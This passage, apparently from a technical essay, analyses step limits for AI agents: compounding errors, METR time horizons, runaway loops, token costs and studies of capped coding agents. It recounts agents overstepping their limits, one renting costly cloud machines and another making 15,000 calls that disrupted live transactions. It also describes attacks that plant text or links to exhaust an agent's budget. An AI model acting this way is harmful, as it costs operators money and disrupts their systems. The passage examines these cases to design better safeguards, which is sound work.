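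Another way to correct errors is to run every step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts at *p* = 0.99, the majority is wrong only when at least two attempts are wrong, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The half-life rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, with three times as many model calls. In theory, correcting errors at every step would therefore make very long runs possible with ordinary models. The calculation only works if the attempts fail independently. When a model misunderstands an instruction, its copies are likely to misunderstand it in the same way and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their addition task and found that it only slightly increased the number of additions the models could complete. With agents, the harness also has to compare the proposed actions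 before it carries one out, because refunding a customer three times does harm, even though looking up a price three times does not.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The best-known test of the simple model on more realistic work uses data from METR. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of agent success against the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

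In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is the *p*ⁿ model with human minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The half-life also determines the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

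People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip.) People may be better than agents at recovering from earlier mistakes. The human results also combine people of different ability, and the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

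Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data. Its extra parameter, κ, describes how the failure rate changes with time. The rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls when κ is below 1. Every AI model had a κ below 1, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a κ of about 0.37. Ord withdrew the constant-rate model because of this result, in a February 2026 note titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord takes a κ of 0.6 as typical for agents.

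An agent with κ = 0.6 succeeds more often on long tasks than an agent with a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, but less often on short ones. On a task four times as long as that horizon, the agent with κ = 0.6 succeeds 20% of the time and the one with a constant rate 6% of the time. If both had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under a constant rate, but only about 37 seconds with κ = 0.6.

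There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that its 99% horizons are 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR had 228. A company that needs its agent to be right 99 times in 100 therefore has no usable horizon and would have to measure the agent on the company's own work.

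The falling curve also can't be read as a description of what happens during a run, because METR's curves compare different tasks, some short and some long, and do not follow one run from its first hour to its tenth. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the combined curve will fall more slowly at the long end even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in the original essay. It also explains how METR's data can suggest a falling failure rate while Sinha and colleagues, who did follow individual runs, saw errors become more frequent.

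Repeated runs of the same task help show how large this effect is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now usually runs each task six times. If each run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would produce six identical results. So most of the uncertainty is about whether the agent can do a particular task at all, and much less comes from bad luck at individual steps.

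That means the checkpoint calculation overestimates how often retries succeed. It used the same 82% chance of success for every attempt, but a segment beyond the agent's ability will fail however often the reviewer sends it back. A checkpoint is still useful there, because the reviewer can see after ten steps that the agent is stuck. After one or two failed attempts, it makes sense to give the segment to a person.

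Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from a constant rate per minute. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the estimated difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

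### Where task horizons stand

Horizons have grown quickly. In METR's original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with more long tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) was reporting about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and already considered that much too low.

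The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because it has too few tasks that the best models can't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

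Choices in the analysis matter more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) examines the human task times. If those times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the horizons' growth rate is much better established than their length.

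For anyone deploying an agent, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters more than either trend. Before the correction, the estimates for Opus 4.6 were 50% success on tasks of 14 hours 30 minutes, almost two days' work, and 80% success on tasks of 1 hour 3 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 4 hours 40 minutes.

In November 2026, METR published a new assessment with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but the models are weaker where success depends on judgement. In one task they had to design new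 tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This matters for long runs because an agent can repair an error only if it recognises it, and automatic checks cannot detect a dull research idea.

Companies' records of their own agents support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are changing the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents handling 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

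*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with the horizon implied by METR's trend. It uses a general index of AI capability to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were roughly 12 and nine minutes. The 26.7-hour figure extrapolates well beyond the range METR could measure, and the internal tasks may include some that no agent could have completed, an objection Naam also discusses. Even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a horizon measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended on a company's own systems.

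### Why working hours do not convert into steps

You can't turn a horizon into a step limit by working out how many steps an agent takes in an hour, because the hours in a horizon measure how long a person would take. METR stresses that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one attempt where a person would write it in pieces, and they have less to look up.

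The number of steps also depends on the tools. If a developer replaces five narrow search functions with one broad one, the agent may need a fifth as many steps for the same investigation, even though the task is no easier for a person. The number also depends on how the harness counts steps. One run of the LangGraph agent could be counted as 17, 34 or 60 steps.

METR times people who are new to the project, as a contractor would be, so its two-hour tasks might take an experienced member of staff much less time. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a long horizon in programming is weak evidence of how well an agent will handle insurance claims.

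Some long jobs are many short tasks done in sequence. METR, for example, counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The same applies to an agent that processes 1,000 invoices. The run may take several thousand steps, but a mistake on one invoice need not affect the next. If the agent gets 99% of them right, the chance that all 1,000 are right is only 0.004%, but the result is about ten wrong invoices rather than a failed run. Giving each invoice a fresh run with its own small step limit keeps the mistakes separate, and checking a sample shows roughly how many there are.

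For work that forms a single chain of steps, the most useful numbers come from the team's own logs, which show how many steps successful runs took and at which steps the others went wrong. Harder tasks take more steps and also fail more often, so a success rate that falls from 90% for ten-step runs to 50% for 40-step runs doesn't show that stopping every run at ten steps would raise the overall rate to 90%.

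## Runaway loops, cost and delay

An agent that can't complete its task may keep trying until something outside the loop stops it. Each attempt tends to cost more than the last, because the model rereads the whole history of the run at every step.

### How an agent gets stuck

A run continues as long as the model outputs another action to try, and some ordinary situations can keep it going indefinitely.

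The simplest cause of a runaway loop is probably an ambiguous error. Suppose the shop's agent asks for the checkout logs and the tool returns only "request failed". If the network dropped for a moment, the agent should try again. If it lacks permission to read the logs, retrying won't help, but the message doesn't distinguish the two cases. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026), a study of what coding agents cost to run, found some evidence that clearer messages help. In 518 cases, the harness shortened a tool result and added a notice saying so. When the notice also suggested what to do next, such as searching for a particular term, the agent narrowed its request 77% of the time. It did so 44% of the time with a bare notice, though there were only 50 of those cases. No agent repeated exactly the same command, so a harness that looks for identical calls would have caught none of the repeated attempts.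 The collection left out runs that reached their step limit, which is where the worst loops would be.

A tool that never succeeds can keep an agent busy even when its error messages are clear. If a developer asks an agent to make a failing test pass but the test is wrong, every change to the code produces a slightly different failure. Each failure looks like new information, so the agent can keep editing for hours without repeating itself.

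Two agents can also get stuck replying to each other. The shop's support agent emails a supplier about a late delivery, the supplier's agent answers and offers further help, the shop's agent thanks it, and the supplier's agent replies to the thanks. Each email starts a new run of one or two steps, so neither agent comes near its step limit. Out-of-office replies caused the same problem long before language models, and email programs now label automatic messages so that other programs don't answer them. A limit on messages per conversation stops these loops between agents.

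The model gets no information about the time or money a run has used unless the harness adds it to its messages, and another attempt always costs little compared with the value of finishing the task. The history may make matters worse, since Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. Many harnesses also summarise the history when it grows too long for the model. A summary may leave out how often the agent has already tried, and it lets the run continue when it would otherwise exceed the model's maximum input and end in an error.

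### The cost of each extra step

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the full history at every step. Let *b* be the number of tokens in the first step's input, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. Let *g* be the number that each step adds through the model's reply and the tool results. Step *k* then reads *b* + (*k* − 1)*g* tokens, and a run of *n* steps reads

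*nb* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

With *b* = 5,000 and *g* = 1,000, the agent reads 95,000 input tokens over ten steps and 5.45 million over 100 steps, about 57 times as many.

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the processed beginning of a text and charge less for it, typically a tenth of the normal price, when a later request begins with the same text. Each step's input begins with everything the previous step read, so only the newest tokens are charged in full. The table uses prices from an example by Kumar, $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, and leaves out the cost of the model's output.

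| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95,000 | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| 50 | 1.5 million | $4.43 | $0.59 |
| 100 | 5.45 million | $16.35 | $1.92 |
| 500 | 127 million | $382 | $40 |

In the 100-step run, 98% of the input comes from the cache. Kumar's figure for real coding runs was almost the same, 98.6%. The study used 600 runs from a public collection, covering two harnesses and two open-weight models, with typical lengths of 60 to 134 steps. The collection had no billing records, so Kumar rebuilt each step's input from the saved messages and simulated the cache. Ignoring the cache made the runs look about seven times as expensive as they were.

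Cost rose roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.23, so doubling the steps multiplies the cost by 2.3, and ten times as many steps cost 17 times as much. The table's last column rises faster, 29-fold between 10 and 100 steps. Kumar's costs include the model's output, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the longer runs also had shorter tool results. The example's *g* is also a little high for this kind of work, since Kumar's averages imply that each step added about 650 tokens.

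The simulation assumed a nearly perfect cache. If the cache worked only half as well, ignoring caching would overstate the cost by 45% instead of sevenfold. Providers delete cached text after a while, so they may charge full price for an agent's history when it resumes after waiting an hour for someone's approval. At step 50 of the example, that raises the price of one step's input from 2 cents to 16, which is trivial compared with the cost of the reviewer's time.

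Warnings about the cost of long runs often leave out caching. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*, Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint estimates that the cost per message in a long chat can rise about 100-fold by the hundredth turn. The formula gives that result only if the starting text is as short as a single turn and nothing is cached. In the example, the input for step 100 costs 21 times as much as the input for step 1 if nothing is cached, and 2.3 times as much with caching.

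A developer can also cut costs by shortening the history or using a cheaper model for some steps, but Kumar found limited savings from both. Shortening nearly all tool results saved 11% to 19%. Switching models partway through a run can even increase the cost, because the new model has nothing in its cache. At step 50, reading the history would cost about 3 cents with a new model at a fifth of the list price, compared with 2 cents with the expensive model that had already cached it.

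The number of steps accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of tool results accounted for only 4%. This is partly by construction, since a run's cost is the total cost of its steps. Kumar does not show that an agent could take fewer steps and still succeed.

A normal run costs most companies too little to justify a strict limit. At these prices, even the input for 100 steps costs less than a minute or two of a senior engineer's time, which fits what the teams told Pan and colleagues. The rare run that costs thousands of dollars is the better financial reason for a limit.

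### An accounting agent's $50,000 hour

One such run, which did not involve an attack, appears in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security-consulting business. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A global financial-services company had an agent that found and corrected discrepancies in its accounts, and the agent could read and change the billing databases directly. It came across a corrupted empty value in a record and called a formatting tool to handle it, but the tool failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

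These figures work out at about $3.33 a call and at least four calls a second. If the calls were evenly spread over a full hour, different budgets would have had very different effects:

| Budget | When it takes effect | Spending by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 paid calls | After 12 seconds | $167 |
| $100 per run | After 7 seconds | $100 |
| Five minutes of running time | After 5 minutes | About $4,200 |
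| 60 calls a minute, with no other limit | Immediately, but the loop continues | $12,000 in the first hour |
| Billing alert the next day | After the loop has ended | $50,000 |

A step limit would probably have helped, but it's hard to tell how much. LangGraph's default limit allows about 12 model calls, so with one paid call per step the agent would have stopped after spending $40. But the agent made four expensive calls a second, which is fast for one that waits for each result before continuing, so it may have made many calls at once or started more copies of itself. With 100 paid calls in every step, the same limit would have allowed 1,200 calls and $4,000 of spending. If each copy had its own counter, the total could have been higher.

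A spending limit is more dependable here because it works however the agent groups its calls. But the harness has to track what each call costs. A budget that counts only the price of model responses would miss the charges from a paid data service the agent uses through a tool.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, recommends checking the budget before every paid call and stopping when a tool fails in a way the agent can't resolve. The second rule might have ended this run after one failed correction. It is harder to write than a spending limit, because a tool can fail for a harmless reason, and an agent that stops at every error won't finish much. A reasonable compromise is to allow two or three attempts per record and then pass the record to a person, so that the rest of the accounts could still go through.

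### A network scan that cost $6,531

DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join on 9 May 2026. The agent introduced itself as a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network, and asked an administrator to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories. Members told it to read the registration guide. The agent also had a key to its operator's Amazon Web Services account, where it could rent computers. The operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

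Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent had rented five machines, each with 48 processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the $6,531 bill to $1,894. Cross blames the size of the machines, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original bill comes to $54 an hour for each machine, and a machine of that size normally costs a few dollars an hour. Data traffic or other rented services may well have made up most of the total.

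A step limit would not have prevented this, because an agent can rent a machine with one tool call, and stopping the agent doesn't stop the charges. A token budget would not have limited the charges either, because they weren't for model use. The operator's key was due to expire the following week, but an expired key only prevents new rentals. At the first day's rate of $272 an hour, the machines and services already running would have cost about $46,000 in a week.

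Wiggers points out in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (InfoQ, 2026) that cloud billing runs about a day behind. A $100 limit on the cloud account would have taken effect after 22 minutes if charges had appeared immediately, but a limit that relied on the bill would have taken effect at about the time the operator shut the agent down.

The control therefore has to act when the agent makes the request. The InfoQ article recommends giving each agent a separate cloud account, with a rule that refuses expensive machine types and an immediate alert whenever an agent tries to create one. The rule would have blocked the five machines before they cost anything. It would not have blocked heavy data traffic from a small machine, so the operator would still have paid most of the bill if most of it came from traffic. An alert that got someone to respond within 15 minutes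 would have held the total to about $70, whatever the cause. A rental function that shuts every machine down after an hour would have limited it to roughly $270.

### Deliberate exhaustion

An attacker can run up these costs on purpose. Capstone Technologies Group reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. The risk arises when an application sets no firm limit on the computing, tokens or paid calls that a request may use. Singh calls the result "denial of wallet". The service keeps answering normally while the bill grows, so monitoring for outages does not detect the problem.

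A limit works against such an attack only if it counts what the attacker is increasing. In one of Singh's examples, the attacker adds hundreds of links to a page that a research agent is likely to read, and each linked page leads to more. If every page leads to ten others, the agent has 1,110 pages to read within three levels. A limit on page requests stops the attack directly, but a limit on model calls is a weak defence because the model can request many pages in one reply.

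Planted text can also lengthen a single model call by leading a reasoning model into a long, useless train of thought. A step limit doesn't prevent this because the call still counts as one step, so each call also needs a limit on output tokens.

Opening a very long document raises the cost of every later step, because the document stays in the history. If an agent opens a 100,000-token file in step 5 of a 50-step run, the model reads it 45 times, for a total of 4.5 million tokens. A limit on the size of tool results prevents this. SWE-agent, one of the two harnesses in Kumar's study, by default cuts results at 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens.

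DN42's members tried some of this on the agent that wanted to scan their network. Lan Tian describes attempts to waste its outbound traffic, which Amazon charges for, and to catch it in tarpits, sites that feed automated visitors endless pages. The operator's bill was therefore probably due to these attempts as well as the agent's own choices.

None of the harness's limits help if an attacker steals the key that the harness uses to pay for the model, because the attacker calls the provider directly and the harness can't count the requests. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves stole a key from METR in March 2026 and used $600,000 of credits before anyone noticed weeks later. METR was not paying for those credits, but a three-person agency in Wiggers's article received a $14,000 bill for a single day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's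 *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to models, and bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars for the victims. A spending limit on each key does protect against this attack, because the provider enforces it before accepting a request.

An attacker can exploit a shared budget. If a company's agent stops for everyone after spending $100 in a day, an attacker can shut it down by making it spend $100. With a limit of $10 per customer, as in Pydantic's example, the attacker needs ten accounts. That is a real obstacle if opening an account requires a payment card, but hardly one if it requires only an email address.

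### Delay in real-time services

Extra steps also take time, and in a live conversation this can be a stronger reason for a limit than money. Suppose a voice agent's model takes 0.8 seconds to respond and each tool call takes 0.4 seconds. The caller waits 0.8 seconds for an answer that needs no lookup. One lookup raises the wait to 2 seconds, because the agent needs one model call to request it and another to answer. Three lookups in a row take 4.4 seconds, which is a long silence on the telephone. If the model requests all three at once and the harness runs them in parallel, the wait is only 2 seconds. A limit of two model calls per answer therefore allows several lookups, as long as none depends on the result of another.

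The limit has to reset each time the caller speaks, because a single limit for the whole call would cut off people with several questions. A larger limit on the whole call is still useful in case a caller, or another company's voice agent, never hangs up.

Averages also understate the problem, because some steps take much longer than usual. If one step in 20 stalls for several seconds, a two-step answer has a 10% chance of including a stall, and a ten-step answer has a 40% chance. A step limit reduces the number of stalls but can't shorten them, so a voice agent also needs a deadline for the answer and a timeout on each tool. When the deadline passes, the harness can play a fixed phrase, without a model call, to tell the caller that the agent is still looking.

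Some requests take longer than any acceptable pause in a call. If a disputed refund takes 20 steps to investigate, the voice agent can take the caller's details, start a separate run with a larger step limit and promise a reply by email. The caller then doesn't have to stay on the line for the two minutes the work takes.

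## What step limits cost in completed tasks

A step limit ends some runs that would have succeeded with more steps and others that would have failed later at greater cost. The balance depends on how long the agent's runs last without a limit and how many of the long ones succeed.

### What a cap cuts off

Suppose the shop's team lets its agent investigate 100 incidents without a limit, then records the length and result of each run.

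| Length of run | Runs | Average steps | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 steps | 50 | 6 | 45 |
| 11 to 20 steps | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| 21 to 40 steps | 15 | 30 | 7 |
| Over 40 steps | 10 | 100 | 1 |

The agent takes 2,125 steps in all and gets 73 diagnoses right. The ten longest runs use nearly half of the steps and produce one correct diagnosis. If a run that reaches its limit counts as a failure, the team can work out how any limit would have changed the number of steps and correct diagnoses.

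| Cap | Total steps | Correct diagnoses | Steps saved per extra diagnosis lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,125 | 73 | |
| 40 steps | 1,525 | 72 | 600 |
| 20 steps | 1,175 | 65 | 50 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 45 | 19 |

The last column compares each cap with the one above it. If an engineer has to take over every failed incident, and each takeover costs as much as 200 agent steps, the cap of 40 is worth having but the lower caps are not.

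The average number of steps per correct diagnosis would be a poor guide to choosing a cap here. It falls from 29 to 18 as the cap tightens, so a team that minimised it would choose a cap of ten steps and leave 55 of the 100 incidents unsolved.

### A cap with a countdown

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2026) tested caps on coding agents. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report or request along with the project's code, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the benchmark's tests, and the solve rate is the share of tasks solved.

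Gao and Peng first ran three 2025 models without a step limit, then capped each model at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile of its uncapped run lengths. After every tool result, the harness added a line with the number of steps left. In another version, the agent started with a lower cap and received a one-time extension to the next cap if it ran out of steps. The table gives the solve rate and total cost for the 100 tasks.

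| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |

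The cap at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24% to 68%. Claude solved four fewer tasks, GPT five fewer and Gemini two more. Gao and Peng call this setting the "sweet spot" and recommend it for teams on a tight budget.

The changes in solve rate are small enough to be chance, because each setting had only one run of the 100 tasks. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared independent runs of a different coding agent on 178 tasks and found that the difference in solve rate had a standard error of 2.7 points. With 100 tasks it would be about 3.6, so two equal settings could come out seven points apart. Gemini's gain is weak evidence that a cap improves an agent's work, and the losses of four and five points could really be close to zero or twice as large.

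The savings are too large to be noise. Gemini's cost fell by 68% although its steps fell by only 28%, which suggests that a few very long runs had accounted for most of the cost. Late steps cost the most, and Google also charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Gao and Peng switched caching off, so the dollar amounts are higher than most companies would pay. Caching would probably change the percentages less. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, stopping at step 60 saves 62% of the input cost without caching and 59% with it.

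It's less clear that the cap saves enough money to justify the tasks it leaves unsolved. Without it, Claude solved four more tasks for an extra $138, or about $35 each, which is less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. The lowest cost per solved task was $1.41, when Gemini's cap was extended from the 25th percentile to the median, but that setting left 45 of the 100 tasks unsolved.

Gemini's lowest cap was 19 steps, because its uncapped runs were short. At that cap, Gemini produced no patch for 63 tasks. Claude's lowest cap was 44 steps and GPT's was about 39. The number of tasks these two models solved fell more gradually than Gemini's as the caps tightened.

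The extensions saved more money. Extending from the median to the 75th percentile cost 12% to 24% less than a fixed cap at the 75th percentile, and extending from the 25th percentile to the median cost 6% to 24% less than a fixed cap at the median. Solve rates stayed within three points of those under the fixed caps. The agent could take the same number of steps either way, so the saving probably comes from the lower limit it saw at the start. Claude seems to finish sooner when the countdown begins at 52 than when it begins at 64.

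If a step limit is too low, letting the harness extend it can also help the agent complete more tasks. Gemini solved 26 tasks with a limit of 19 steps, and 55 when the harness could add nine or ten more. This raised the total cost of running the task set by $26.

Gao and Peng believe that a countdown keeps the agent focused. On one bug, the uncapped Gemini agent misread an error message and spent 82 steps rewriting code and repairing its own damage. The capped agent found and fixed the fault in 35. In ten more runs of each, the capped agent solved the task eight times and the uncapped agent four. On another task, Claude succeeded four times in ten with an extension and twice with a fixed cap of the same total length. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Gao and Peng had picked both tasks because the original runs showed the effect.

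### The same cap without a countdown

Yang and colleagues at Huawei studied the 75th-percentile cap without running the models again, using about 6,000 runs they had recorded of eight open-weight models on tasks from the same benchmark. They replayed the commands of a run to recover the patch as it stood after each one, then ran the benchmark's tests on it. Replaying works for studying a cap because a limit that the model doesn't know about has no effect on the run until the limit is reached.

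In five sets of runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lowered the solve rate by 8 to 16 points, a much worse tradeoff than the one Gao and Peng reported.

Gao and Peng rescored their uncapped runs as if the harness had stopped each one at the cap without warning, and counted every stopped run as a failure. With the cap at the 75th percentile, Claude's solve rate fell from 75% to 63%, Gemini's from 63% to 54% and GPT's from 62% to 54%. These losses of 8 to 12 percentage points are within the range that Yang and colleagues found.

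In the recalculation, long runs failed more often than shorter ones, but a third to a half of them succeeded. Of the 25 Claude runs above the 75th percentile, 12 solved the task, compared with 63 of the other 75. Above the same percentile, 9 of 25 Gemini runs and 8 of 24 GPT runs succeeded.

The difference between the studies cannot come mainly from the choice of models, because it appears within Gao and Peng's results for the same three models. How unfinished work is handled seems to matter much more. In both calculations, a run that reaches the cap submits nothing. When Yang and colleagues assumed instead that the harness submits the patch as it stands, the loss shrank to at most 4.3 points for the same saving, about what Claude and GPT lost with the countdown.

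Much of the countdown's benefit may therefore come from getting the agent to hand in its work on time. At the 75th percentile, three or four tasks in 100 ended without a patch with the countdown, compared with 24 or 25 without it. A harness can get some of the same benefit by saving the current state of the files when it stops the run. This is fairly safe for a patch, because someone can test it before using it. It would not help with the half-finished warehouse transfer, because the unfinished work is already in the live records.

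Retries could also have helped Gao and Peng's capped agents, whose rules allowed up to three attempts at a task if the agent had not yet produced a patch. But the reported totals seem too low to include retries at the cap. Three 19-step attempts at each of Gemini's 63 empty tasks would have taken 3,591 steps, and the total for all 100 tasks was 1,749. Either the harness didn't retry runs that reached the cap, or the totals leave out the retries and the true savings are smaller. Retries may not have completed many more tasks anyway. In Yang and colleagues' data, an independent second run succeeded only 16% of the time when the first had failed.

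The scoring also differs. Yang and colleagues compared caps using an older method that missed some code changes and so treated some finished patches as empty. Correcting this raised some models' solve rates by up to seven points, but they did not redo the cap comparison. The agreement between the two studies makes the broad result believable, but the exact losses are uncertain.

### Caps that were too low, and caps that hardly mattered

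A cap can also stop work that was going well. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with twelve descriptions of each, for 2,700 runs in all. The median run took between 12 and 38 steps, depending on the task, but 112 runs reached the initial cap of 60. Smékal reran those with a cap of 120, and 108 of them finished.

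Almost all of the runs stopped at 60 steps could have succeeded, then, and the cap was mostly cutting off useful work. But the repeat runs started from scratch, and some may have needed fewer than 60 steps the second time, so all 108 can't be attributed to the higher cap.

Runs that began with a sparse description took more steps and reached the low cap more often. Cutting a full specification to a short user story raised steps by about 16% and cost by 30%. If a company sets its cap using carefully written test tasks, the cap could mainly stop work for employees who write brief requests.

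Raising a cap has less effect once most of the useful work fits under it. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to write an entire Python library from a specification, starting with an empty folder. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores rose steadily as the cap went from 50 to 200 steps, then barely changed. Without a cap, the model averaged 182 steps and its longest run took 394, so a cap of 200 must still have interrupted many runs.

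The scoring probably explains why those interruptions lowered scores so little. Each score was the share of the original library's tests that the agent's version passed, using whatever was in the folder at the end, so a run stopped at step 200 still got credit for every part it had finished. In SWE-bench, by contrast, a patch that fixes half of a bug gets no credit.

A higher step limit doesn't help an agent that stops early on its own. GPT-5 averaged 78 steps in the same benchmark, and in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. It tended to stop and wait for a user to confirm the next stage, but the experiment had no user.

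A larger budget may also do little for problems that are too hard. *Codoku* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) gave five recent models puzzles that required filling gaps in a program so that it followed a set path and returned set values. Each run could use up to one hour, $15 and 128 model requests. Of the 1,500 runs, 784 ended at one of these limits: 694 at the time limit, 56 at the request limit and 34 at the money limit. A higher step limit alone would therefore have helped very few of them.

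Li and colleagues then doubled all three budgets for GPT 5.6 Sol on the largest puzzles. The model solved eight more out of 54, and 40 still ran out of time. It solved 11 more when they raised its reasoning effort. It isn't clear which 54 puzzles they used, because their main results list 54 of these puzzles as solved and 46 as unsolved. Whether the model initially failed 54 puzzles or 46, at least four in five of those failures remained after the doubling.

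### Stopping once the tests pass

A step limit applies whether or not the work is already done. Yang and colleagues studied whether a coding agent could stop once its own tests pass. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through shell commands, the project's tests passed during 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. The model then ran another 18 commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, it submitted the patch it already had when the tests passed.

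On 386 new runs, a rule that ends the run when the tests have passed twice on the same patch saved 23% of the cost and lowered the solve rate by 1.0 point. This result did not meet the standard set in advance for preserving quality, which required the data to rule out a loss of more than two points. Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% of the cost but lowered the solve rate by up to 3.9 points.

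The effect varies between harnesses and models, and a simple formula separates the causes:

change in solve rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

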